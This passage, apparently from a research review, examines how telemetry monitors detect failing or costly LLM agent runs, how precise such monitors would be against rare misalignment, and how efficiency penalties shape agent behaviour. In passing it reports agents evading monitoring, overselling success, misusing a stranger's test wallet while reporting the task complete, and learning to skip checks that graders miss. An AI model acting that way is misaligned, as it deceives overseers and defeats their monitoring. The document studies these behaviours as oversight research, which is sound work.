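Even an alarm raised during a run saves money only if much of the run remains. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this on 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. One agent directed the work, another searched the web, and a third ran calculations. Each run had at most eight steps and a soft limit of 25,000 tokens.

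The harness added warning labels to the record during the run. The labels marked repeated actions, blocked near-duplicate searches, a streak of tool failures, several steps without new information, missing evidence, and calculations that produced no output. Another label marked runs that were using up their budget while yielding little information. In the table, a failed run is one that ended without an answer the directing agent considered usable.

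| GAIA level | Runs | Failed runs | Runs with a warning | Tokens spent after the first warning, in failed runs with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 53 | 22 | 23 | 54.5% |
| 2 | 86 | 33 | 44 | 63.8% |
| 3 (hardest) | 26 | 12 | 16 | 46.8% |

Of the 83 runs with a warning, 56 were among the 67 failed runs and 27 were among the 98 usable ones. The warnings therefore caught 84 percent of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 28 percent. Having any warning had a correlation of 0.55 with failure, compared with 0.27 for total tokens.

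Part of that advantage may come from how failure was defined. Some runs were counted as failures because they ended in a repeated-action loop, the same behavior the loop warning detects. The label "usable" was also lenient. When a language model graded 30 of the usable answers against GAIA's reference answers, it accepted only 12.

In these failed runs, an average of 58.1 percent of tokens came after the first warning, so an immediate stop could have saved at most that share. Stopping every run at its first warning would also have lost the 27 usable runs that had a warning, lowering the share of usable runs from 59 to 43 percent.

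Li and colleagues tried a gentler response on ten level-2 tasks. After a loop warning, the system had to vary its search, and after a warning about missing evidence, it had to open a source. Eight of the ten runs gave a usable answer. At the 62 percent success rate previously seen at that level, eight or more successes would occur by chance about 20 percent of the time.

The share of tokens after the first warning fell from 63.8 to 30.4 percent, but the 30.4 percent figure comes from a single run, because only one of the two failures had a warning. Li and colleagues call the comparison directional and say the pilot is too small to estimate the trade-off between accuracy and cost.

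### How many alarms would be real

Precision, as explained earlier, falls as bad runs become rarer. With *b* for the share of runs that are bad, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, it is

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

In Dubey's simulation, a monitor detected 71 percent of failed runs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of healthy ones. If one run in five fails, then in 10,000 runs a monitor with those rates would flag 1,420 of the 2,000 failures and 400 of the 8,000 healthy runs, so 78 percent of its alarms would be correct.

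Now suppose the monitor is looking for misalignment, that one run in 10,000 is misaligned, and that the monitor catches misaligned runs as often as it catches failures. The last assumption is generous, since a misaligned agent may work smoothly. In 10,000 runs, the monitor would flag about 500 healthy runs and have a 71 percent chance of catching the misaligned one, so only about 0.14 percent of alarms would point to a misaligned run. The table repeats the calculation with the rates from live runs.

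| Monitor | Detection | False alarms | One run in 5 is bad | One in 100 | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey, simulated telemetry | 71% | 5% | 78% | 13% | 0.14% |
| Dubey, live runs | 54% | 17% | 44% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues' warnings | 84% | 28% | 43% | 3% | 0.03% |

The 0.14 percent figure is too high for an agent that also malfunctions. If one run in five fails for ordinary reasons, the monitor flags such failures too, and the misaligned run is hidden among about 1,820 alarms instead of 500. The share of alarms that indicate misalignment falls to about 0.04 percent.

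If one run in 10,000 is misaligned, a monitor's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.007 percent for half its alarms to be real. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low would take about 42,000 healthy runs with no false alarms, while Dubey's comparison had 63 healthy runs.

#### No test on misaligned runs

The closest available test is Dubey's on ATBench, a set of agent runs labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor caught 31 percent of the unsafe runs, with an AUROC of 0.779. It caught 51 percent of the runs in which the agent used more privileges than it needed, and 4 percent of those in which it gave inaccurate information. But an unsafe run is not necessarily misaligned, because the label also covers runs in which the agent trusted a tool's output without checking it, which is usually a mistake rather than misalignment.

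Monitors that learn from healthy runs can also be trained on misbehaviour by mistake. Most developers would choose runs that completed the task as their healthy examples. The agent that paid its fee from a stranger's test wallet reported its work as complete, so a run like that could be included. If an agent misbehaved in the same way in most of its runs, the monitor would learn to treat the misbehaviour as normal.

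*TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that may suit this problem better because it uses the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls instead of cost. But it classifies runs as normal or abnormal, and an abnormal run can be harmless.

### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm can lead to a hint to the agent, a human review, or the end of the run. Each response does some harm when the alarm is false.

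#### A hint to the agent

A hint can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, higher than that of any telemetry monitor above. When the model predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the conversation.

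On questions that required several facts, the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64 percent to between 35 and 39 percent, while that of GLM-4.7 fell by at most 4 percentage points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, where agents often abandoned a correct answer they were about to give.

Vasudev and colleagues calculate the effect from three rates, which a developer can estimate by running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention:

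change in success = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

Intervening helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *p* is the failure rate without intervention, *r* is the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of successes that it ruins. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12 percent and *d* about 56 percent, so the threshold was 82 percent. The agent failed 89 percent of the time, and intervention helped slightly. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best clear gain was 2.8 points. The same policy would have made an agent that usually succeeds perform worse.

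Dubey's repair experiment worked better because its alarms were more precise. When one of the simple checks failed, the harness returned the agent to an earlier step and named the failed check. This rescued 45 percent of failed runs, compared with 16 percent when the agent only tried again. No successful run had triggered an alarm, so *d* was zero, and overall success rose from 52 to 73 percent.

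Agents may also ignore a hint to stop. Yang and colleagues asked a coding agent after its first passing test whether it wanted to submit, and it agreed in only 6 to 7 percent of cases. When it carried on, its patch was usually already correct.

#### A human look

Reviewers can examine a run without disturbing it, but their time is limited. In the example with 10,000 runs and 1,820 alarms, spending five minutes on each alarm would take about 150 hours. A language model could screen the alarms first, though it would dismiss some real ones. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, and it caught 55 percent of faults with 5 percent false alarms. It caught every case where the agent drifted from its goal but only 18 percent of those with corrupted content, where the telemetry monitor did well. An overseer who used both on every run could therefore catch faults that either one alone would miss.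 But if the judge only reviews runs that the monitor has flagged, it can't catch faults the monitor missed.

The reviewer also has to find the cause. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) notes that CUSUM detects a change but doesn't identify its cause. *Agent ATO* (2026) describes a tool that draws an agent's actions on a timeline above a graph of its token use. In one case study, the graph showed which runs had long model output, suggesting a problem with reasoning, and which had large tool results, suggesting that the agent was reading too much at once. This evidence comes from one agent on two tasks.

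#### A stop

Stopping a run saves the most money, but it also does the most damage when the alarm is false. The risk grows if a monitor checks the run repeatedly, because a run that would have succeeded has to pass every check. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each let through 98 percent of successful runs. If the two checks wrongly stop different runs, only 96 percent pass both. With six such checks, the share could fall to 88 percent.

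Ruan and colleagues also found that it is hard to decide from an agent's behaviour whether to stop a run early. They tested small models on a crafting game and a simulated shop. Scores based on observable signs, such as output length and error messages, were barely better than chance after the first round and became useful only around the third or fourth, when more than a third of the runs had already ended. Scores based on the model's internal activations were useful sooner. In the best case, using them to stop runs saved 60 percent of generated tokens while keeping about 90 percent of successful runs. This method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial provider usually don't have.

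Stopping a run is easier to justify when continuing can't help. In Dubey's live tests, retrying fixed most cases of goal drift, but when a tool was broken, the retry fetched the same broken result. Stopping the loop ended the run after 10 steps instead of 30.

The harm from a wrong stop also depends on what the agent has already done. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on responsible AI, says the need for real-time detection depends on the stakes of an agent's actions and whether someone can reverse them. A research agent stopped by mistake can start again, though it will use more tokens. An airline agent that hits its cap after cancelling a flight but before booking the replacement leaves the customer without a seat, so its harness should let it finish the exchange or hand the case to a person.

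## What do deployed agents show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks, where researchers choose the tasks and can check whether the agent succeeded. In everyday use, requests are vaguer, users interrupt, and there is often no test that can determine whether the work was right. Company records show that loops and heavy spending are common in real use, but they rarely show whether the expensive runs failed, and none shows how many were misaligned.

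### Loops in Meta's coding agent

The most detailed production data on loops come from Meta. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a coding assistant that thousands of Meta developers use in their code editor. They read runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories. They then used a language model to look for the same problems in 42,807 runs sampled at random from five weeks of use. The model found at least one problem in 29.2 percent of runs and a loop in 5.21 percent.

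| Problem | All sampled runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% | 18.69% | 13.19% |
| Repeated tool-call failures | 14.02% | 10.99% | 11.08% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.62% | 6.55% | 5.20% |
| Loops | 5.21% | 2.18% | 3.59% |

The loop rate is approximate. The researchers required the classifier to have at least 80 percent precision, so up to a fifth of the flagged loops could be false alarms. They don't report how many loops it missed. Their definition of a loop also includes repeated edits to one file, which Bai and colleagues found are common in successful work.

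Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Sonnet 4.5 but looped more often. The two models may have received different tasks, but the result suggests that a model that loops more doesn't necessarily disregard the user's instructions more. An overseer who used loops to judge which of the two followed instructions better would have picked the wrong one.

Unrequested changes come closest to misalignment, although an agent can make them because it misread the request. Nanda and colleagues don't report whether runs with these changes used more tokens than others. Because the categories came from runs that users disliked, they may leave out misbehaviour that users never noticed.

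### Interrupting the loops

The Wink system runs a second model alongside the agent. This observer reads the run so far at fixed intervals (every five steps in one experiment) and checks for the problems in the table. If it finds one, the harness adds a reminder to the agent's context, for instance to reuse a file it has already read instead of opening it again. The agent doesn't wait for the observer, and the developer doesn't see the reminder.

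Nanda and colleagues measured recovery in 10,554 conversations with at least one reminder. Another language model read the 15 steps after the reminder and counted the agent as recovered if the problem had stopped and the agent was making clear progress. The last two columns below combine the published counts.

| Problem | Recovered, one reminder | Recovered, several reminders | Recovered, all | Share that received several |
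|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 94.3% | 73.8% | 79.6% | 71% |
| Tool-call failures | 91.6% | 87.9% | 90.3% | 37% |
| Departures from the instructions | 87.8% | 78.5% | 83.5% | 47% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% | 84.9% | 51% |

The recovery rate in the abstract, about 90 percent, covers only conversations with one reminder. That group is partly selected for success, because an agent that keeps looping gets another reminder and moves to the group with more than one. Loops have the lowest recovery rate when the two groups are combined, although they look like the easiest problem to fix among conversations with one reminder.

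Some agents would also have recovered without help, and Nanda and colleagues note that this sometimes happened before a delayed reminder arrived. Their separate experiment allows for this by comparing two random sets of runs. The observer checked both sets, but only one received reminders. It found a problem in 18.61 percent of checks on runs without reminders and 15.14 percent of checks on runs with them, a reduction of about a fifth. The published *p*-value of 0.00003 overstates the certainty of this difference because the test treats several checks of the same run as independent.

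In a 15-day trial on live traffic, the group with Wink used 5.3 percent fewer tokens per session, and developers intervened 4.2 percent less often. The paper does not specify whether the token figure includes the observer's own use. The trial did not measure whether more tasks succeeded, but the drop in developer interventions suggests that the reminders helped somewhat. The agent ignored the reminder in 37 percent of the failed recoveries that the team read, and stopped work too early in 22 percent.

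### A week of GitHub Copilot

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed a much larger set of records with much less detail, covering 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users of GitHub's coding agent during one week in June 2026. They grouped user requests by what the agent did in response. In one group, with 9.1 percent of requests, the agent kept trying despite repeated tool failures. The median request in this group took 36 model calls, compared with 4.5 for all requests. If the group's average is also close to 36, these requests accounted for about two-fifths of all model calls.

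Liu and colleagues conclude that tool failures can multiply computing use by up to four. Their grouping can't establish this because the number of model calls was one of the measures that defined the groups. A request in which a tool failed once and the agent quickly recovered would probably have ended up in a different group.

It is also unclear how many of these requests went wrong. Programmers learn from failed builds, and Liu and colleagues describe agents that worked through build errors and missing dependencies before reaching a solution. To protect users, the researchers collected no prompts, tool arguments or model outputs, so their records can show that five commands failed in a row, but not whether the agent sent the same command each time or whether the user got what they wanted.

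The records do show how a failure increases resource use even if the agent responds sensibly. A failed build often added seven to eight times as many tokens to the context as a successful one, because compilers print long error messages. At the 95th percentile, a failed terminal command took 48 times as long as a successful one.

Users also affect the cost. When they replied within two minutes, the provider could typically reuse at least 95 percent of the prompt from its cache. After more than ten minutes, it could reuse almost none and had to process the history again. Changing models cut average reuse to 8 percent, and users or Copilot's automatic routing often switched models after an error or a rate limit. Two runs with identical steps can therefore differ in cost because one user took longer to reply.

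Long sessions are normal in this traffic. The median Copilot session had 15 model calls, but the average was about 41, and a tenth of sessions had more than 100. *TraceLab* (2026) describes the same pattern in Claude Code and Codex sessions, where a few very long ones dominate. Copilot sessions were also longer at weekends, averaging about 27 to 33 model calls, compared with 22 to 28 on weekdays. A threshold based on weekday use would raise more alarms at weekends even if the agent had not changed.

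Repetition also has innocent causes. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses 24 hours of traffic from three deployed applications, including 141,376 sessions with a search agent. Different sessions often made the same tool requests, which the paper treats as an opportunity to store and reuse results. The company pays for the same look-up many times even though no single agent has repeated itself.

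### Discarded code and misleading reports

Developers throw away a large share of the code that agents write. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The logs contain prompts, tool calls and token counts, and link each session to the code that the developer committed (saved to the project's history). Only 59.4 percent of the agents' code reached a commit. Developers deleted nearly 30 percent, and agents overwrote most of the rest.

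Most of these sessions still seem to have succeeded. A language model rated each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5 percent scored at least 50. An agent can therefore produce this much waste and still satisfy the request, and some of the deleted code may have helped the developer choose a better design. The ratings are probably too high, because developers may not have recorded sessions they abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 20 percent of the total and scored zero, the average would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

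The developer's way of working also affected the cost. The median cost per 100 committed lines was $2.71 in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, compared with $0.92 where the developer and the agent both contributed. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of request and project.

One of the few estimates of misaligned behaviour in real use also draws on the SWE-chat logs. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce used language models to judge 8,600 transcripts from SWE-chat and its own coding work. According to Baumann and colleagues, Transluce found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9 percent of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling of success in 1.8 percent. Some overselling may be unintentional, so the 1.8 percent probably includes malfunctions.

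Both rates are far higher than the one run in 10,000 used earlier to illustrate rare misalignment. If a monitor with Dubey's live-run rates detected evasion as well as it detects ordinary faults, about 6 percent of its alarms would be correct at a rate of 1.9 percent, compared with 0.03 percent at one in 10,000. SWE-chat includes token counts, so researchers could test whether the evasive sessions used more tokens than others, but Baumann and colleagues don't make that comparison.

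### What an engineer's token spend measures

Companies often see each employee's token total but not the content of any run. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, examined how closely that total follows a programmer's output. They matched five weeks of token use by 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, with the engineers' commits. They compared each engineer's weeks with one another, which removed the effect of stable differences between people, such as role or habits.

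When engineers used twice their usual number of tokens, they made only about 10 percent more commits that week. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. Most of the variation was between engineers, and the heaviest users were largely the same people throughout the five weeks.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much spending had no connection with commits. Their lower bound was 3.0 percent of tokens, which counted only weeks with above-median spending and no commits. For an upper bound, they fitted a curve to how spending rose with commits and extended it to zero commits, where the remaining spending came to about two-fifths of all tokens.

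The upper bound includes the fixed cost of using an agent and any spending on planning, research or code review, so it is not an estimate of waste. In a separate survey at the company, technical staff reported using coding agents for something other than coding in 89 percent of their evaluations. Staff also reported waste. Of the 67 substantive answers to a question about lost time, 49 percent described wrong or poor output. A token count includes both the non-coding work and the waste, and can't separate them.

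Spending beyond what an engineer's commits predicted had almost no correlation with bug-related commits the next week (0.03). This is only weak evidence against treating unusually high spending as a sign of faulty work, because many bugs take longer than a week to surface. The high-spending weeks had longer sessions and more use of a newly released model, and weeks on that model used about 45 percent more tokens for the same number of commits.

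The heaviest third of users accounted for 79 percent of all tokens. By the same curve, 36 percent of their tokens were unrelated to commits, compared with about half for everyone else. An overseer who singled out the heaviest users would therefore find the most unexplained tokens, but also the people whose token use was most closely tied to their commits.

People can also increase token use on purpose. Agarwal and colleagues cite press reports, which they call anecdotal, that engineers at some companies inflated their use after employers or colleagues began ranking people by it. JetBrains had no spending target, so this is unlikely to explain its results, but elsewhere a large bill could come from an employee trying to rank higher.

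The study covers one company, which builds AI coding tools and may have been testing some of them. It reports each person's use as a weekly total, so it can't show which runs went wrong.

### The survey behind the 97 percent figure

Cognizant (2026), a technology services company, reports that 97 percent of organisations have had an agent session "escalate beyond expected cost or activity". Between 27 August and 5 September 2026, it surveyed 250 managers responsible for technology spending in the US, the UK and India, all directors or above at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Cognizant has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software for making AI costs predictable, which it promotes in the same article.

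The figure counts organisations that have had at least one such session, and almost any large user of agents would qualify. If only about one session in 2,900 costs more than expected, a company that has run 10,000 independent sessions has a 97 percent chance of at least one. The description sets no minimum for the excess, so a session that cost slightly more than someone expected could count. Cognizant doesn't publish the survey question itself.

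In Cognizant's survey, runaway sessions had a material effect on the budget or operations at 36 percent of organisations. Cognizant attributes many unexpectedly large bills to repeated steps, loops or excessive data retrieval, but gives no breakdown of causes. It also acknowledges that the survey doesn't prove a direct link between runaway agents and the budget overruns that 72 percent of organisations reported.

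Loop breakers, which stop an agent that keeps repeating itself, were the least common safeguard in the survey, at 32 percent. With a random sample of 250, this figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Senior finance managers may also not know what their engineers' software does. For example, a team that uses OpenHands has a stuck detector in its harness, even if its finance managers don't know about it.

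Monitoring can itself become expensive if another model does it. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton describes customers who spent more on monitoring their agents and storing telemetry than on the original application, though he doesn't name them or give amounts. Rules that only count repeated calls avoid most of this cost.

### Two people who found the bill

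Reed Albergotti, technology editor at Semafor, discovered from his payments that an AI agent had been stuck in a loop (Albergotti, 2026, *AI makes mistakes, too*). His spending on AI had been fairly low before a two-week trip to Europe in 2026. He had asked OpenAI's Codex to revive an ambitious project on a computer at home and had set no limit on automatic $5 top-ups. He had a poor connection while travelling and didn't check on the agent. After he returned, he found that OpenAI had charged him more than 20 times on some days, for a total of just under $500, while the agent reviewed the same data over and over.

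The repeated charges were a good sign of malfunction in this case, because they were far above Albergotti's usual spending and nobody was using the computer. A daily limit on top-ups would have stopped the agent sooner. The cause is less certain, because Codex generated its explanation after the event, that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally", and Albergotti doesn't describe checking this against the logs.

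Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, noticed his bill sooner. Mint, citing a Fortune interview, reports that he checked his phone at dinner and found that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost him $1,000. His account was topped up automatically in steps of $1,000, so the charge only roughly indicates how much the agent had used.

Jenkins attributed some of the spending to the agent's mistakes and to work that had drifted from the original task. He also said that users can encourage an agent to keep exploring an idea until it ends up somewhere they never intended. There is no sign that his agent was stuck in a loop. The charge prompted him to look, but it didn't show how much of the $1,000 had paid for useful code.

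In both cases the account holder found the problem. Neither man mentions a warning from the provider or describes an agent pursuing a goal of its own. The agent that mined cryptocurrency and the one that spent a stranger's test currency, both described earlier, were in training, not in everyday use.

### What nobody has counted

Albergotti and Jenkins each describe one expensive episode but don't give the number of ordinary sessions, so readers can't tell how unusual it was. Cognizant counts companies instead of sessions. The Meta and Copilot studies do give totals, but they don't report how often the looping or expensive runs finished the job. Without that figure, an overseer can't calculate how often an alarm based on production behaviour would be right.

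Ordinary development records make the gap worse because, as *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) points out, they leave out failed retries, abandoned sessions and long repairs that never lead to a commit. *AgentLogs* (2026) partly fills the gap with a public dataset of about 28.5 million tool calls from cloud agents on GitHub, along with prompts and reasoning, from both successful and failed sessions. Researchers could use it to compare how often agents repeat steps in each. But it has no commits and doesn't identify the model for about a quarter of sessions.

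None of these sources reports how many expensive sessions were misaligned. Researchers could estimate this by randomly sampling expensive and ordinary sessions and having reviewers judge them without knowing their cost. If 1.9 percent of ordinary sessions were misaligned, which is Transluce's figure for evasion, and the rate among expensive ones were twice as high, about 1,200 sessions of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The most expensive tenth of SWE-chat, about 1,800 sessions, would be large enough. The researchers would also have to compare sessions of similar length, because longer ones give agents more opportunities to misbehave.

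## What is lost when agents are penalised for using too much?

Developers can lower an agent's score for every step or token it uses, either during training or when comparing agents. This penalty can remove real waste, but it can also discourage agents from checking their work, making long attempts at hard tasks, and writing out reasoning that an overseer might have wanted to read.

### A price per step

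The simplest efficiency penalty subtracts a price for each step from the reward for success:

score = *s* − *λn*

Here *s* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, *n* is the number of steps and *λ* is the price of a step. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens whatever raises the average score. An activity that adds *k* steps and raises the success rate by *Δ* therefore pays only if

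*λ* < *Δ*/*k*

Suppose the cancellation agent can check its work before finishing. The check adds 8 steps and raises the success rate from 80 to 90 percent. If each success earns a reward of 1, the check increases the agent's expected total only when the penalty per step is below 0.10/8, or 0.0125. At that penalty, 80 steps cancel the reward for one success.

Training responds only to the successes that the grader detects. If the grader confirms that the ticket was cancelled but rarely detects a wrong refund, it might register only 2 points of the 10-point gain. The limit then falls to 0.02/8, or 0.0025. At any penalty per step between 0.0025 and 0.0125, the agent learns to skip a check that is worth the extra steps to the airline. The table uses a penalty of 0.005 and assumes that a run without the check takes 20 steps.

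| | Steps | Real success | Success the grader sees | Real score | Score used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 20 | 80% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| With the check | 28 | 90% | 82% | 0.76 | 0.68 |

After training, the developer would see 29 percent fewer steps and a two-point drop in measured success, but the real drop would be ten points.

The penalty also affects when an agent gives up. If another attempt takes *m* steps and succeeds with probability *q*, it is worth making only when *q* is greater than *λm*. With a penalty of 0.005 per step, a ten-step attempt needs more than a 5 percent chance of success. This would usefully stop an agent that keeps retrying downloads while the network is off. But if the penalty is the same for every task, regardless of how much success is worth, it would also stop an agent that has a 4 percent chance per attempt of finding a serious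 security flaw, even if the flaw matters far more than an airline ticket.

If the step penalty also applies to failed runs, an agent that sees no likely solution scores best by stopping at once. A run that fails after 5 steps scores −0.025, while one that fails after 60 scores −0.30. An overseer might read the resulting short runs as efficient.

### What extra effort buys

How much a penalty reduces success depends on what the extra steps and tokens were achieving. In the reasoning-effort experiment described earlier, Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at high effort than at low, but maximum effort brought no measurable further gain. At maximum effort it wrote 6.6 times as much reasoning per run as at low effort, and the judge that Zeng and colleagues used still classed 66 percent of that reasoning as useful.

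Most of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change, even when the extra effort improved results overall. Between low and high effort, 69 percent of the additional tokens went to such tasks, and 27 percent went to tasks that changed from failure to success. Between high and maximum effort, the shares were 81 and 12 percent. An agent that knew in advance which tasks needed more thought could save most of the extra tokens without solving fewer tasks. Agents seem ill-equipped to do this, since they predicted their own token use poorly in Bai and colleagues' experiment. A uniform penalty would discourage extra tokens on all tasks, including those that need them to succeed.

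Another drawback of a fixed limit is that it cuts off the end of a run, which tends to contain the least waste. On most of the benchmarks and effort settings that Zeng and colleagues tested, the share of waste in the reasoning was highest early in the run and lower towards the end. Limits can also stop runs that would have succeeded, as the 60-turn limit on Kimi K3 did in the experiment described earlier.

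### Training agents to use less

Developers have found several ways to reward brevity without applying a flat penalty to every run. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on small reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

- ThinkPrune cuts off each response at a fixed length and rewards it only if the part that remains gives the correct answer. Responses already under the limit face no further pressure.
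- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and subtracts a penalty for missing it in either direction.
- The group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem. Correct responses gain from being shorter than the others, while wrong ones can lose for being long but never gain for being short.

The last rule removes the incentive to fail quickly. DEPO, a method for agents that use tools, avoids the same problem by giving its efficiency bonus only to good runs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DEPO*, define the bonus as

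bonus = *α*₁/(average tokens per step) + *α*₂/(number of steps)

The constants *α*₁ and *α*₂ set the weight of each kind of economy. The researchers trained two models on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and BabyAI, a grid world with simple commands. They first had each model imitate successful runs, then trained it, with and without the bonus, to prefer good runs to worse ones. Each cell below gives the success rate, tokens generated per run and steps per run.

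| Model and task | Imitation only | Preference training | Preference training with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WebShop | 47%, 840, 6.4 | 48%, 776, 9.0 | 50%, 633, 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BabyAI | 77%, 836, 13.1 | 87%, 342, 10.1 | 88%, 327, 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 44%, 1,014, 6.3 | 54%, 886, 8.2 | 56%, 726, 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BabyAI | 47%, 2,062, 22.5 | 58%, 1,199, 22.8 | 75%, 893, 16.7 |

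The paper's headline saving of 60.9 percent is for Llama on BabyAI, where tokens fell from 836 to 327. Preference training without the bonus lowered them to 342, so the bonus accounted for only 15 of the 509 tokens saved. But that comparison understates the effect of rewarding economy, because both versions learned from examples that already favoured short runs. Chen and colleagues took their good examples from runs with fewer than seven steps and contrasted them with runs of more than seven.

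The researchers write that rewarding economy only among successful runs preserves the long reasoning that difficult tasks need. But a task that takes ten steps would have no good example under this rule, and the model might learn that long runs are bad.

The largest gain, for Qwen on BabyAI, came from failing less often. With the bonus, its successful runs used more tokens, 464 instead of 350. The averages imply that failed runs used far more, about 2,400 tokens without the bonus and 2,200 with it, so total use fell mainly because a larger share of runs succeeded. An agent can therefore use fewer tokens overall without using fewer when it succeeds.

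Chen and colleagues' success measure covers the whole of these simple tasks, so their results are good evidence that training can teach agents to use fewer resources and still succeed when the grader detects what matters. The results can't show what happens when the grader misses most of the benefit of a check.

### Saving without retraining

Other methods change what the model reads or how it works, without changing the model itself. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, read 100 runs by a coding agent and found three kinds of text the agent didn't need: useless output, such as a long list of passed tests; repeated code; and expired material, such as files that turned out not to contain the bug. Almost every run contained some of this text. The average run built up 48,400 tokens over 40 steps, but the agent processed about a million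 because it reread its history at each step.

The AgentDiet system has a cheaper model rewrite long steps soon after the agent takes them. In one case, the model replaced a list of passed tests with a short note and kept the one failure, which shrank the step from 1,995 tokens to 259. AgentDiet uses a separate model because agents were bad at doing this themselves. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, often carried on fixing the bug even when told only to erase old text.

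AgentDiet reduced input by 39.9 to 59.7 percent and total cost by 21.1 to 35.9 percent, and Xiao and colleagues report no loss of performance. Cost fell less than input partly because the second model also costs money, and partly because changing earlier text makes the provider reprocess everything after it instead of using the cache.

Planning methods are meant to prevent the extra steps. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code a tool that draws a function as a graph of its possible execution paths or of how data moves through it. The agent marks where it thinks the fault is, states how the graph should change, edits the code, and checks whether the new graph matches the plan. In one example, the agent took 50 model calls and 2.70 million tokens to fix a bug without FlowPlan, and 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens with it.

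Both agents had found the right file by their second call. The ordinary one then made 27 more calls before its first edit and 21 after it, mostly testing and checking. When the ordinary agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software bugs, it used about two-thirds of its tokens after its first substantial edit. Whether FlowPlan is safe therefore depends on what replaces those tests, although the agent can still choose to run them. A matching graph confirms that the agent made the change it planned, but not that the plan was right. Sepidband and colleagues name incomplete plans and imprecise fault location as the main remaining problems.

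A third approach is to learn from earlier tasks in the same project. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with an outside controller that reduces recurring resource use caused by the environment.

| Method | What it changes | Reported saving | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPO's bonus | The model's training | 4 to 26% of generated tokens, compared with preference training alone | 1 to 17 points higher |
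| AgentDiet | The history the agent rereads | 21 to 36% of total cost | No loss reported |
| FlowPlan | How the agent plans and checks a repair | 6 to 68% of tokens | No significant change |
| TokenEconomizer | Recurring costs across a series of tasks | 18 to 31% of token cost | Comparable |

These savings can't be ranked, because the methods have different baselines and count different things. FlowPlan showed no significant change, but it was tested on 158 to 218 tasks per benchmark, too few to rule out a loss of a few points. In its baseline runs on SWE-bench Pro, 98 percent of the tokens were cached text, so halving the token count would not necessarily halve the bill.

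### How removing tokens can raise the bill

Removing tool output sometimes raises costs. Weinberger and Hozez (2026) report a case in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* in which removing 38.4 percent of tool output increased the cost by 6.8 percent. Agarwal and colleagues, who cite this case, attribute the increase to extra turns in which the agent diagnosed problems and reread what was missing, but Weinberger and Hozez are more cautious about the cause.

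In one experiment, Claude Code worked on 103 tasks, in 712 normal runs and 712 runs with an experimental compressor called RTK-ML. The compressor shortened the output of shell commands from an estimated 5.62 million tokens to 3.46 million, but the average bill rose by 6.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 11.3 percent). The success rates were too close to distinguish, at 96.2 percent without compression and 97.5 percent with it.

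The compressor could save little because tool output accounted for only about 3.3 percent of the total cost in the researchers' breakdown, while the system prompt and tool descriptions accounted for about 75 percent. Cutting tool output by 38.4 percent therefore saves only about 1.3 percent of the bill. Runs with the compressor also averaged 4.69 turns, 5 percent more than the 4.46 without it, and the agent had to reread the whole history on every extra turn.

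It is less clear why the runs grew longer. Of 100 tasks the researchers examined individually, 87 had less than 0.1 percent of their tool output removed, so missing text can't explain higher costs on those tasks. Across tasks, the correlation between the amount removed and the change in cost was only 0.15. RTK-ML also reordered search results and could add hints about which files to read, and either change might have altered the agent's behaviour. Weinberger and Hozez call the extra diagnosis and rereading a possible mechanism.

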